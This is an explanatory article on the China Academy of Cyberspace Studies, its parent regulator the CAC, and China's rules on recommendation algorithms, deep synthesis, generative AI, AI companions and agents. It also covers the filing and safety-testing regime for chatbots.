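# The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and China's rules on algorithms and generative AI

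## What the academy is and whom it serves

The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies (中国网络空间研究院) is a research institute in Beijing, founded in 2015. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator of the internet and online content. The academy writes yearly reports on the internet, publishes a policy magazine and has built a language model for its own use.

The CAC led the writing of China's three main rules on algorithms and AI-generated content. The recommendation provisions, in force since March 2022, cover the systems that choose what users see in feeds and search results. The deep synthesis provisions followed in January 2023 and cover text, images, audio and video that AI has made or altered. The interim measures of August 2023 cover generative AI services such as chatbots. An institute this close to the regulator might help write such rules, explain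 them once they are out, or only report on them, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

### The regulator above it

The CAC is one office with two names, and its staff and director are the same under both. Under the first (国家互联网信息办公室, literally "State Internet Information Office"), it is a state agency that makes rules, grants licenses and punishes companies. Under the second, it is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the executive arm of a Communist Party commission that answers to the Party's Central Committee. The byline of *把握数智发展时代潮流 促进网络空间命运与共* (2026), an essay on international cooperation in cyberspace by the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, lists him as deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, director of the Party commission's office and director of the state office.

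The office began as a regulator of content. In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved it as an offshoot of its own Information Office, which was the public name of the Party's External Propaganda Office. For a while it existed in little more than name. In February 2014 the Party created a central leading group for cybersecurity and "informatization" (the spread of digital technology through government and the economy) and made the office its executive arm. The office then became the Cyberspace Administration of China in English but kept its Chinese name. The State Council gave it its initial regulatory powers the same year, and in 2018 the leading group became today's commission.

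Later laws extended the CAC's remit well beyond content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gave it a coordinating role over other agencies, and two laws of 2021 added data security and the protection of personal information. The CAC is still tied to propaganda work, as every director so far has also been a deputy head of the propaganda department.

Officials still describe the job largely in terms of content. *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), a review article in the CAC's magazine 中国网信, covers a year of what the Party calls "online ecosystem governance" and divides the work into promoting mainstream values and cleaning up "disorder". The article presents AI as both a new technical support for that work and a new test of it. Because this is the office's own account, it is good evidence of how the regulator thinks but not of how well the policy works. The focus on content also helps explain why China's rules on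 algorithms and chatbots contain so many duties about what those systems may show people.

### The academy

The academy opened early in 2015 with the approval of the Central Committee and the CAC, about a year after the Party reorganized the CAC. Chinese ministries usually set up institutes of this sort as "public institutions" (事业单位), which the state funds and staffs but which have no power of their own to license, fine or make rules. The academy fits that pattern, and the CAC and its partner ministries, rather than the academy, sign the rules on AI.

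The academy's stated task is broad. When it released its latest yearly reports in November 2026, one of its officials said that it would keep working on major questions in the internet field and wanted closer ties with research institutes, universities and think tanks around the world, according to 新华网's *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026). There is little firm public information about the academy's budget, size or internal departments. Its parent body, the CAC, also publishes little about its own structure or personnel beyond short biographies of its director and deputy directors.

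The academy has also drawn on people outside its own staff, at least in its early years. The author's note to Shen Yi's *网络安全博弈与中美战略关系稳定* (2016), a paper on cybersecurity in China-US relations, lists Shen as an associate professor, deputy director of Fudan University's center for cyberspace governance and "specially appointed researcher" (特约研究员) of the academy. The note does not show whether Shen worked regularly for the academy or only held the title.

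Yang Shuzhen was the academy's first president, and Xia Xueping held the post as of 2022. Xia may still be in office, but 新华网's November 2026 report doesn't confirm it. The report identifies the official it quotes only as a "responsible comrade" (负责同志), the usual Chinese term for a senior official whom a press release leaves unnamed.

The academy's best-known publications are two annual blue books, one on the internet in China and one on the internet worldwide. It has led the writing of both since 2017. The 2026 editions came out on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the CAC organizes every year.

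The magazine, 《中国网信》, launched in March 2022 with an opening message from Zhuang Rongwen. *Wangxin* (网信) is short for the Chinese words for cybersecurity and informatization, so the title means roughly "China Cybersecurity and Informatization". Some English accounts mistranslate it as "China Internet Information Center", the name of an unrelated body that runs a news portal. Journalists tend to call the magazine the CAC's, while reference works attribute it to the academy. They can both be right, because every Chinese periodical has a supervising authority as well as a sponsor that produces it. In practice, the CAC's director publishes at length in the magazine, so the academy acts as the CAC's in-house publisher.

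The academy also publishes books under its own name, and its leaders and researchers publish signed commentary in the press, some of it on AI governance.

### The Xi Jinping Thought model

The academy drew most of its foreign attention in May 2024 for a large language model, the kind of system that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 20 May, the magazine's account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, announced that the academy had produced the model. The model's material included Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine of China's leader, which has been part of the country's constitution since 2018. *AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reported the news the next day and said it was "hard to believe they're serious".

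The academy's team built on an existing model instead of training one from scratch, so the project was more modest than the headlines suggested. In *New Chinese chatbot was trained on President Xi Jinping's philosophies on socialism*, Butts reported for the trade site Tom's Hardware that the team started from a "registered domestic open source commercial pre-trained language model", meaning a Chinese model that another developer had already trained and released for commercial use. The reports do not name the model. "Registered" probably translates 备案, the filing that providers of public AI services make with the CAC. If so, the regulator's own institute chose a base model that had been through the regulator's process.

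The team added seven collections of documents to this. Six came from the CAC and dealt mostly with information technology, and the seventh was Xi Jinping Thought, according to *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*, an Associated Press story in The Independent. Butts gives English names for some of the others: a general knowledge base on "network information" (most likely *wangxin* again), a "dynamic" one, one of journals and one of reports. He treats Xi Jinping Thought as a single book, while the Associated Press describes it as a database.

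In the South China Morning Post, Sylvie Zhuang's *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* gave the doctrine more weight. Zhuang wrote that the model's core content was the doctrine together with selected cyberspace themes in line with the official narrative, and a caption called the model "based largely" on the doctrine. The Associated Press count makes "largely" look too strong but does not rule it out, since one of seven databases could still hold a large share of the text and neither outlet gives the databases' sizes.

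The word "trained" may also be inaccurate. The announcement, as quoted by The Independent, says users could pick a category of knowledge base and put questions to it. Nobody can switch parts of a finished model's training data on and off, so this feature suggests retrieval, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents for relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. The team may have done both, training the model further on the seven collections and also letting it search them. If it was mainly retrieval, the doctrine was more in the documents supplied to the model than in the model itself.

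Press reports agree that the academy launched the model for internal use. Sylvie Zhuang described a closed system, still in internal testing and not open to the public. Butts wrote that it would run on a dedicated server inside the academy even after testing ended. That seems inconsistent with his suggestion in the same article that ordinary citizens would soon be asking it how to be better socialists. Engadget's *Sure, why not* said a wider release was possible later.

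The model was an office assistant that could answer questions, outline and draft reports, summarize, and translate between Chinese and English. It is unsurprising that an institute whose main business is compiling reports would want such a tool. According to The Independent, the academy said the model mainly served to demonstrate development and practical applications in cybersecurity and IT research.

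Most coverage of the academy's model dates from around its announcement, and what has happened to it since is unknown. There is no good evidence that the academy either opened it to the public or dropped it. The Party newspaper *People's Daily* has a similar but separate model, trained on Xi's speeches, which Alex Colville tried out in *China Chatbot 10* for the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. How the academy's model behaves can't be inferred from accounts of that one.

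### Bodies with similar names

News stories about the model use different English names for the academy. The South China Morning Post called it the China Cyberspace Research Institute, and the Associated Press used both "China's cyberspace academy" and "China Institute of Cybersecurity Affairs" in one article. "Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies" is also common. These names all refer to the same institute, and the safe way to confirm a reference is to check the Chinese name.

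The academy is easy to confuse with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, or CAICT (中国信息通信研究院), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT also writes about AI policy. Its *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), for example, deals with the use of large models in government work. A CAICT paper on AI is therefore evidence of thinking around the industry ministry, not of the views of the CAC or the academy.

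The Cyber Security Association of China (中国网络空间安全协会) is closer to the academy, because the CAC approved its formation and has authority over it, but it is a membership body rather than a research institute. It started in March 2016 with 257 members, more than 190 of them corporate, and the head of Tencent, Ma Huateng, was among its first vice chairs. Its AI projects include a Chinese-language text collection for training models. In September 2026 it released version 4.0 of the collection, which is 120 gigabytes, according to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026). The academy's seven databases have no known connection with that collection.

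### What a departmental rule is

All three of the CAC's rules on algorithms and AI are departmental rules (部门规章), which are binding law made by a ministry or similar agency within its own field. The CAC has issued departmental rules since 2017. The constitution ranks highest in Chinese law, followed by laws (法律) passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, administrative regulations (行政法规) issued by the State Council, and then departmental rules. The titles reflect this ranking. Ministries call their rules "provisions" (规定) or "measures" (办法), and may not call them "regulations" (条例).

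The low rank has practical effects. A departmental rule must carry out something that a law or a State Council act already provides for, and without such a basis it may not add to people's duties or reduce their rights. This is why the CAC's rules open by listing the laws they rest on, among them the Cybersecurity Law. A rule can itself create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, so the regulator needs a law to impose heavier penalties. Judges in administrative cases must apply laws and State Council regulations but need only "refer to" departmental rules, so they can decline to apply a rule that conflicts with a higher-ranking text. The low rank may make little difference to a company, since the agency that wrote the rule also enforces it.

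A rule usually starts inside the agency, where officials put it on a work plan and write a draft, often after consulting other ministries, companies and experts. Outsiders see very little of this stage, which is where a research institute would have the most to contribute. The agency then publishes the draft and takes public comments, normally for at least 30 days. Its legal staff revise the text, the leadership adopts it at a formal meeting, and the head of the agency signs the order that publishes it. When several ministries issue a rule jointly, as with the interim measures, the head of each must sign. The agency also sends the finished rule to the State Council for the record.

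Rulemaking can be quick. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and the final interim measures in July. The measures took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft was published.

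## What the three rules require

Each of the CAC's three rules followed public or political trouble caused by a new kind of online service, first news feeds, then face-swap apps, and then chatbots. The rules overlap, so a single app can easily fall under all three, and the later rules borrow labels and procedures from the earlier ones.

### The recommendation provisions

The trouble over news feeds centred on Toutiao, an app from ByteDance, which later made TikTok. Toutiao's software chose stories to match each reader's interests, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app needed no editor-in-chief and would not try to teach its users values. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan's 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the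 official response. The *People's Daily* soon ran an editorial calling for editors who could guide the public. In September 2017 the newspaper's website ran attacks on recommendation algorithms three days in a row, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan thinks the Party objected mainly because it had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and ByteDance had handed that decision to an algorithm.

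The CAC published a draft rule in August 2021 and signed the final version that December with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, provides the full text in English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 2 covers any service that uses algorithms to provide information to users in mainland China. It names five types of algorithm: those for generating content, personalising it, ranking it, filtering searches, and dispatching or making decisions. The rule therefore covers video feeds, search engines, shopping sites and the systems that assign orders to couriers.

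Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", official phrases for material in line with the Party's message. Under Article 11, they must set up ways for staff to intervene by hand, and must actively show such material on home pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-ups. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate those same lists or to use algorithms to sway public opinion, so platforms must adjust their rankings for the state's purposes but not for their own.

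Users' best-known right comes from Article 17, which requires a provider to offer either recommendations that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns algorithmic recommendation off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that the system has attached to them, and a provider whose algorithm has a major effect on someone's interests must give that person an explanation. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary from 2022, reports that the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao had the switch in their settings, and describes trying it on both. Article 11 requires approved content to appear on the front page even when personalisation is off.

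On prices, Article 21 forbids "unreasonably differentiated treatment" based on a customer's tendencies or buying habits. For instance, a site may not charge a regular customer more because its data show that the customer rarely compares prices. The rule does not ban all personalised prices or define "unreasonable".

Article 20, on workers, requires platforms that dispatch work to protect pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that set orders, wages, hours and rewards. It contains no numbers, such as a minimum delivery time. Its origin differs from that of the other articles. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into food couriers, whose delivery times an algorithm had cut so short that they ran red lights and rode against traffic. The investigation went viral, and advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that the outcry was the reason for Article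 20.

Providers must also avoid designs that lead users into addiction or overspending (Article 8), explain the basic workings of their algorithms (Article 16), and protect children and older people (Articles 18 and 19). Services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly the power to sway or rally the public, must file their algorithms with the CAC and undergo a security assessment (Articles 24 and 27). This public opinion test also appears in both later rules.

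The penalties in the recommendation provisions are small and vary by article. Article 31 covers breaches of some articles, including the one requiring an off switch. It allows warnings and orders to correct, followed by a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to $15,000) if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious. It does not cover the articles on approved content, workers and pricing, which Article 32 leaves to other applicable laws and rules. A courier platform that ignores Article 20, on workers, therefore faces no fine under the recommendation provisions.

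### The deep synthesis provisions

In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one famous actress's face with another's. It spread immediately, and within two days he had taken it down and apologised. By April a committee of the national legislature had proposed a civil-code ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store, and the CAC quickly issued rules on online audio and video that required labels on deepfakes.

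Those rules were vague, and the CAC later wrote a fuller set. In 2020 Tencent, which owns WeChat, had published a report arguing that the term "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. Sheehan suggests this partly backfired, because the regulators adopted its broad definition along with the gentler name. Article 23 of the final rule covers text, speech, music, images, video, digital characters and virtual scenes. The CAC and two ministries signed the rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

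The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English translation in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, divide duties among three groups. Service providers, the companies that offer deep synthesis tools to users, carry most of them. They must check each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish anything (Article 9). They must review both what users type in and what the system produces (Article 10). When someone uses the service to spread false information, they must act to correct it and report the case (Article 11).

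Technical supporters are companies that supply the technology for a service, such as a firm that licenses its face-swapping model to an app. They share the duties that concern the technology, which are to keep training data secure, review algorithms regularly, and assess the security of tools that can edit faces or voices or produce content touching on national security or the nation's image (Articles 14 and 15). They must also file with the CAC (Article 19).

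Users may not make or spread prohibited content or fake news (Article 6). If a tool can edit faces or voices, its provider and technical supporter must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is edited and get that person's separate consent (Article 14), but neither company has to check that users have done so.

The rule requires two kinds of label. Article 16 requires an unobtrusive technical mark on everything the service generates or edits, which in practice is a hidden watermark or data inside the file. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label on content that might confuse or mislead the public. It lists humanlike chat and writing, cloned voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. For other content, the provider only has to offer a function for adding one. Article 18 prohibits anyone from removing or hiding either kind of label.

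Unlike the recommendation provisions, this rule sets no fines of its own. Article 22 refers to the penalties in other laws and calls for heavier ones where the consequences are serious. Article 21 also lets the authorities tell a risky service to stop updating or to stop registering new users.

### The interim measures

ChatGPT already fell within the deep synthesis provisions, which cover question-and-answer systems, but the regulators had not foreseen how capable or popular such systems would be. The CAC alone issued the draft measures on generative AI, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final text, including the ministries of education and of science and technology and the main economic planning body. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates the draft, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative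 Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains the final version. Although only three months separate them, the two versions differ a great deal.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt if the public in mainland China has no access (Art. 2) |
| Security assessment | Every public service (Art. 6) | Only services that meet the public opinion test (Art. 17) |
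| Quality of training data | Providers must "be able to ensure" that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| After a bad output | Retrain the model within three months (Art. 15) | Retrain or take similar steps, with no deadline (Art. 14) |
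| Users' real names | Required (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden (Art. 11) | No such ban, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None of its own (Art. 21) |

The change to the accuracy requirement probably mattered most to developers. Language models make factual errors that no developer knew how to eliminate. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described the draft's requirement that data and output be true and accurate as potentially insurmountable for chatbots. A company can meet a duty to take effective measures even if its chatbot is sometimes wrong.

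Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other institutions that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The draft was less clear than the final text. In DigiChina's English translation, it covers research and development whether or not a public service follows, but the Chinese can also be read as covering them only when one does. The final exemption would also apply to the academy's own Xi Jinping Thought model as long as it is used only internally.

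Some of the loosening was smaller than it looks. Library of Congress' *China* (2023), a comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version drops the sentence making providers responsible for the legality of their data sources. But Article 7 still requires them to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. The deep synthesis provisions still require real-name checks. The final version also drops the specific fine, but Article 21 lets the authorities suspend a service and apply the penalties in other laws, which can be far higher. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a year's turnover.

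The limits on political content did not loosen in the same way. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids content that promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, violent and obscene material, and "fake and harmful information". The final text drops the draft's catch-all ban on anything that might upset economic or social order, but adds to the list the clauses on national security and the nation's image.

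The final text also added Article 20, which lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that reach users in China and break the rules. In practice, this means blocking them.

### One app under all three rules

If a company offers the Chinese public a chatbot that also makes images, the interim measures govern what the chatbot may produce, what data the company may train it on and how the company handles users' conversations. Article 12 of the measures requires the company to follow the labeling rules in the deep synthesis provisions, so every picture needs a hidden mark, and a picture with a realistic face also needs a visible one. The company must also verify users' identities. If someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a different expression, the app has to prompt that user to get the colleague's consent.

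The recommendation provisions also apply, because their Article 2 includes algorithms that generate content. If the company adds a feed of pictures that other users have made, it must let users turn off personalised recommendation and must carry approved content on the front page.

A company can also have different roles under different rules. A developer that sells access to its model through a programming interface may be only a technical supporter under the deep synthesis provisions, but it is a provider under the interim measures (Article 22).

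### Labels, companions and agents

The CAC has since extended the three rules without replacing them. Its *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), better known in English as the labelling measures, was issued jointly with three other agencies in March 2025 and took effect on 1 September. Article 1 lists the recommendation and deep synthesis provisions among the measures' legal bases. The measures specify the form of the two kinds of label: text, sounds or graphics that people can notice, and metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated and names the provider. They also require platforms where people share such files to check the metadata and tell viewers whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), enforcement of the AI rules intensified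 in 2026, and labelling was one of the main reasons.

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, in the state newspaper China Daily). The measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, but not customer service bots, work assistants or teaching tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an article-by-article guide from a law firm, stresses that companion services must still comply with all three earlier rules.

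The new duties cover much more than content. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member (Article 14 or 17 in the firm's grouping), and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other human-like service. Providers must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous conversation with a companion. If a user appears to be considering suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers also need separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information from users' chats, unless a law provides otherwise. The rules bring back fines, which are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan where a breach endangers life or health and causes harm.

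Some large companies withdrew features before the deadline. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down the custom agents in Doubao and Qwen by 15 July, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Doubao's announcement cited "product adjustments", but the timing suggests that the new rules are the more likely reason. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories. Some users therefore lost AI characters they were attached to, although the rules were meant to protect such users.

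董慧娟 and 汪彬's *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), published in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, argues that the measures define key concepts poorly, leave it unclear which companies they regulate, and use too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable. It proposes taking users' mental condition into account. The CAC has also sought comments on a draft rule for digital virtual humans. 段, 王 and colleagues' *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) describes this rule as filling the gap between chat companions and physical robots.

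AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have a policy document but no departmental rule. The CAC, the planning body and the industry ministry issued it on 8 May 2026, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that it lists 19 areas of use, from scientific research to social governance. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, translated a *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), in which a CAC official named the risks as leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The policy document, also translated by Sinocism, calls for tools to detect, block and reverse an agent's non-compliant behaviour, and for mandatory standards in fields such as health care and transport. A document of this type cannot create fines, and for now the binding duties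 on agents come from the three rules and from general laws on data and cybersecurity.

### Political control and user protection

Critics see the rules mainly as censorship, and much in the texts supports that view. Sheehan calls information control a central goal of all three. The first rule grew out of the Party's anger at a news app, and each later rule repeats the demand for correct values. Identity checks make it easy to trace a forbidden image or question to a person. Vague phrases such as "harming the nation's image" give companies a reason to block more than the law requires.

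Defenders can point to the off switch, the limits on pricing, the consent rule for faces and the protection of children, none of which the Party needs to control the news. Public anger led to some of these rules, and some had effects. An engineering manager at a delivery platform told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan, one of the two dominant platforms, said in its public filing that its system calculates four delivery times and gives the courier the longest. It is less certain that couriers' lives improved. Sheehan found only anecdotal evidence, which suggested the work was still gruelling.

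The changes between the draft and final texts are a weaker argument for the defence. They show that the regulators listened to industry, or at least worried about holding it back, but changes that help companies do not always help users. The regulators dropped the draft's ban on profiling users from the final interim measures. DigiChina points out that they also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final recommendation provisions. Neither change altered the political requirements.

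Sheehan concludes that the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but no similar protection from the party-state. That fits the texts, which place nearly every duty on providers and hardly any on the authorities beyond keeping what they learn confidential. It also fits what happened to the couriers, since police were detaining the leaders of their strikes while officials were drafting rules to protect couriers from algorithms.

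## How algorithms and models are filed with the regulator

The CAC runs two filing systems, one for algorithms and one for generative AI services. Filing (备案) means giving the authorities specified information about a product for their records. The recommendation provisions created algorithm filing in 2022, and the deep synthesis provisions extended it. Generative AI filing began under the interim measures and is far more demanding. A company that trains its own model and offers it to the public as a chatbot normally goes through both.

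### Who has to file

Both systems depend on the public opinion test, which the recommendation provisions do not define. The phrase comes from a 2018 rule on security assessments, issued by the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. That rule covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. Video feeds clearly fit this description. Public chatbots also file, although a service that talks to one person at a time fits it less well.

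*Regulating AI in China* (2024), by the lawyers McLellan, Leung and Qu, says the test is potentially so broad that most providers would file their algorithms voluntarily. Local officials encourage this, so a company gains little by arguing that its product doesn't meet the test. Guangzhou's official filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, tells every company that uses recommendation algorithms to serve users to file, although the article it cites applies only to services that meet the test.

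### Filing an algorithm

Under Article 24 of the recommendation provisions, a provider can start a service before filing but must file within ten working days of starting it. The provider first submits details about itself through an online system run by the CAC. Once officials accept these, it describes the algorithm and the product that uses it. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the provider manages algorithm security, a security self-assessment, and the text it proposes to make public.

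The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that one app can require filings from two companies, because technical supporters must file too. The firm also notes that the online form puts deep synthesis and the older category of content-generating algorithms under one heading, which in effect settled a dispute over whether they differ.

Under Article 25, the authorities have 30 working days to process a filing. If the papers are complete, they must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. Otherwise, they must refuse it and explain why. Once a filing is accepted, the provider displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry. It has ten working days to report later changes. A provider that never files risks a modest fine under Article 31.

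The CAC published its first 30 entries in August 2022 and its first list of deep synthesis algorithms in June 2023 (Latham & Watkins, 2023). Each public entry briefly describes the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, where the company uses it and what it is for. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, Carnegie Endowment, December 2022) relied largely on the registry's instruction manual because the full filings were not public. The manual showed that the regulator also collected information about training data and required the self-assessment. The public entries don't disclose what data shaped an algorithm or what risks the company found.

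### A chatbot's route to launch

A company that has trained its own language model and wants to offer the public a chatbot must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under Article 17 of the interim measures. The article doesn't describe a separate filing for the model. The CAC created that procedure while putting the measures into practice, and companies call it "large-model filing" (大模型备案).

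According to the Guangzhou guide, Banyan first reports to the CAC's provincial office, which gives it a form. Banyan then describes the chatbot's functions, algorithm, training data and content moderation. It adds a security assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

Banyan must also hand over working test accounts, some with its content filters on and some with them off. The unfiltered accounts let officials see what the model itself produces. Without them, a company could use a long list of banned words to hide a model's bad outputs.

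### The safety tests

The tests come from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The first version was a technical document, TC260-003, which Zou and Zhang (2025) date to 29 February 2024 in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. The current version is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it in full into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

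The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, so companies are not legally required to follow it. But its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration, and Banyan is very unlikely to get a filing number without meeting it. Forty-one organisations drafted it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but not the academy.

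The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and closely match the content banned by Article 4 of the interim measures. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

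| What Banyan tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video used | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
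| The model's answers, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Banyan draws these questions from banks that it must update every month. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The two refusal banks must have at least 500 questions each. Banyan must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

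Under the last row of the table, a company cannot pass with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A general chatbot must therefore give acceptable answers on these subjects. A specialised model, such as one for engineers, may leave out subjects outside its field but must then refuse questions about them.

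The pass marks are averages over all the risks, so a model can pass even if it fails every question on one of them. If Banyan's main bank has 2,000 questions and only 50 concern separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5 percent. The refusal test has the same weakness, since 20 questions on one risk are only 4 percent of a bank of 500 and the model may miss 5 percent. The officials' own tests may catch such a failure.

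In its introduction, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. Those parts include procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. Checking where billions of pages came from is much harder than putting 1,000 questions to a chatbot, which a regulator can do in a few days.

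### Review and launch

The provincial office reads Banyan's documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, it explains what to change, and Banyan can revise the documents or adjust the model and resubmit. Once satisfied, the office passes the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology again. If Banyan fails this review, it has to start the process over.

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Filing times vary, and a first-time applicant elsewhere may wait longer. The officials also said that Beijing had 216 filed models, the most in the country.

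Once the chatbot passes review, the CAC gives Banyan a number and adds the chatbot to its public list. Banyan also files its algorithm through the online system, and can now launch. It must show the model's name and number prominently in the app or on the product's details page. After an important update, the standard calls for Banyan to repeat its own safety assessment.

The process would have been easier if Banyan had built its chatbot on a model that another company had already filed. An app that calls such a model directly, for instance through a programming interface, needs only registration (登记) with the local CAC office. Banyan would still have had to submit documents and test accounts, but not a security assessment report, and it would have received a "launch number" (上线编号) instead of a filing number.

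### How many services have filed

The CAC publishes running totals. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

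| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figure of 105 is the total at the end of 2025 minus the 330 registrations that MLex reports for that year. Registration is now growing faster than filing. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications while the CAC accepted 133 filings, which suggests that more companies are building on filed models than are getting new models through review.

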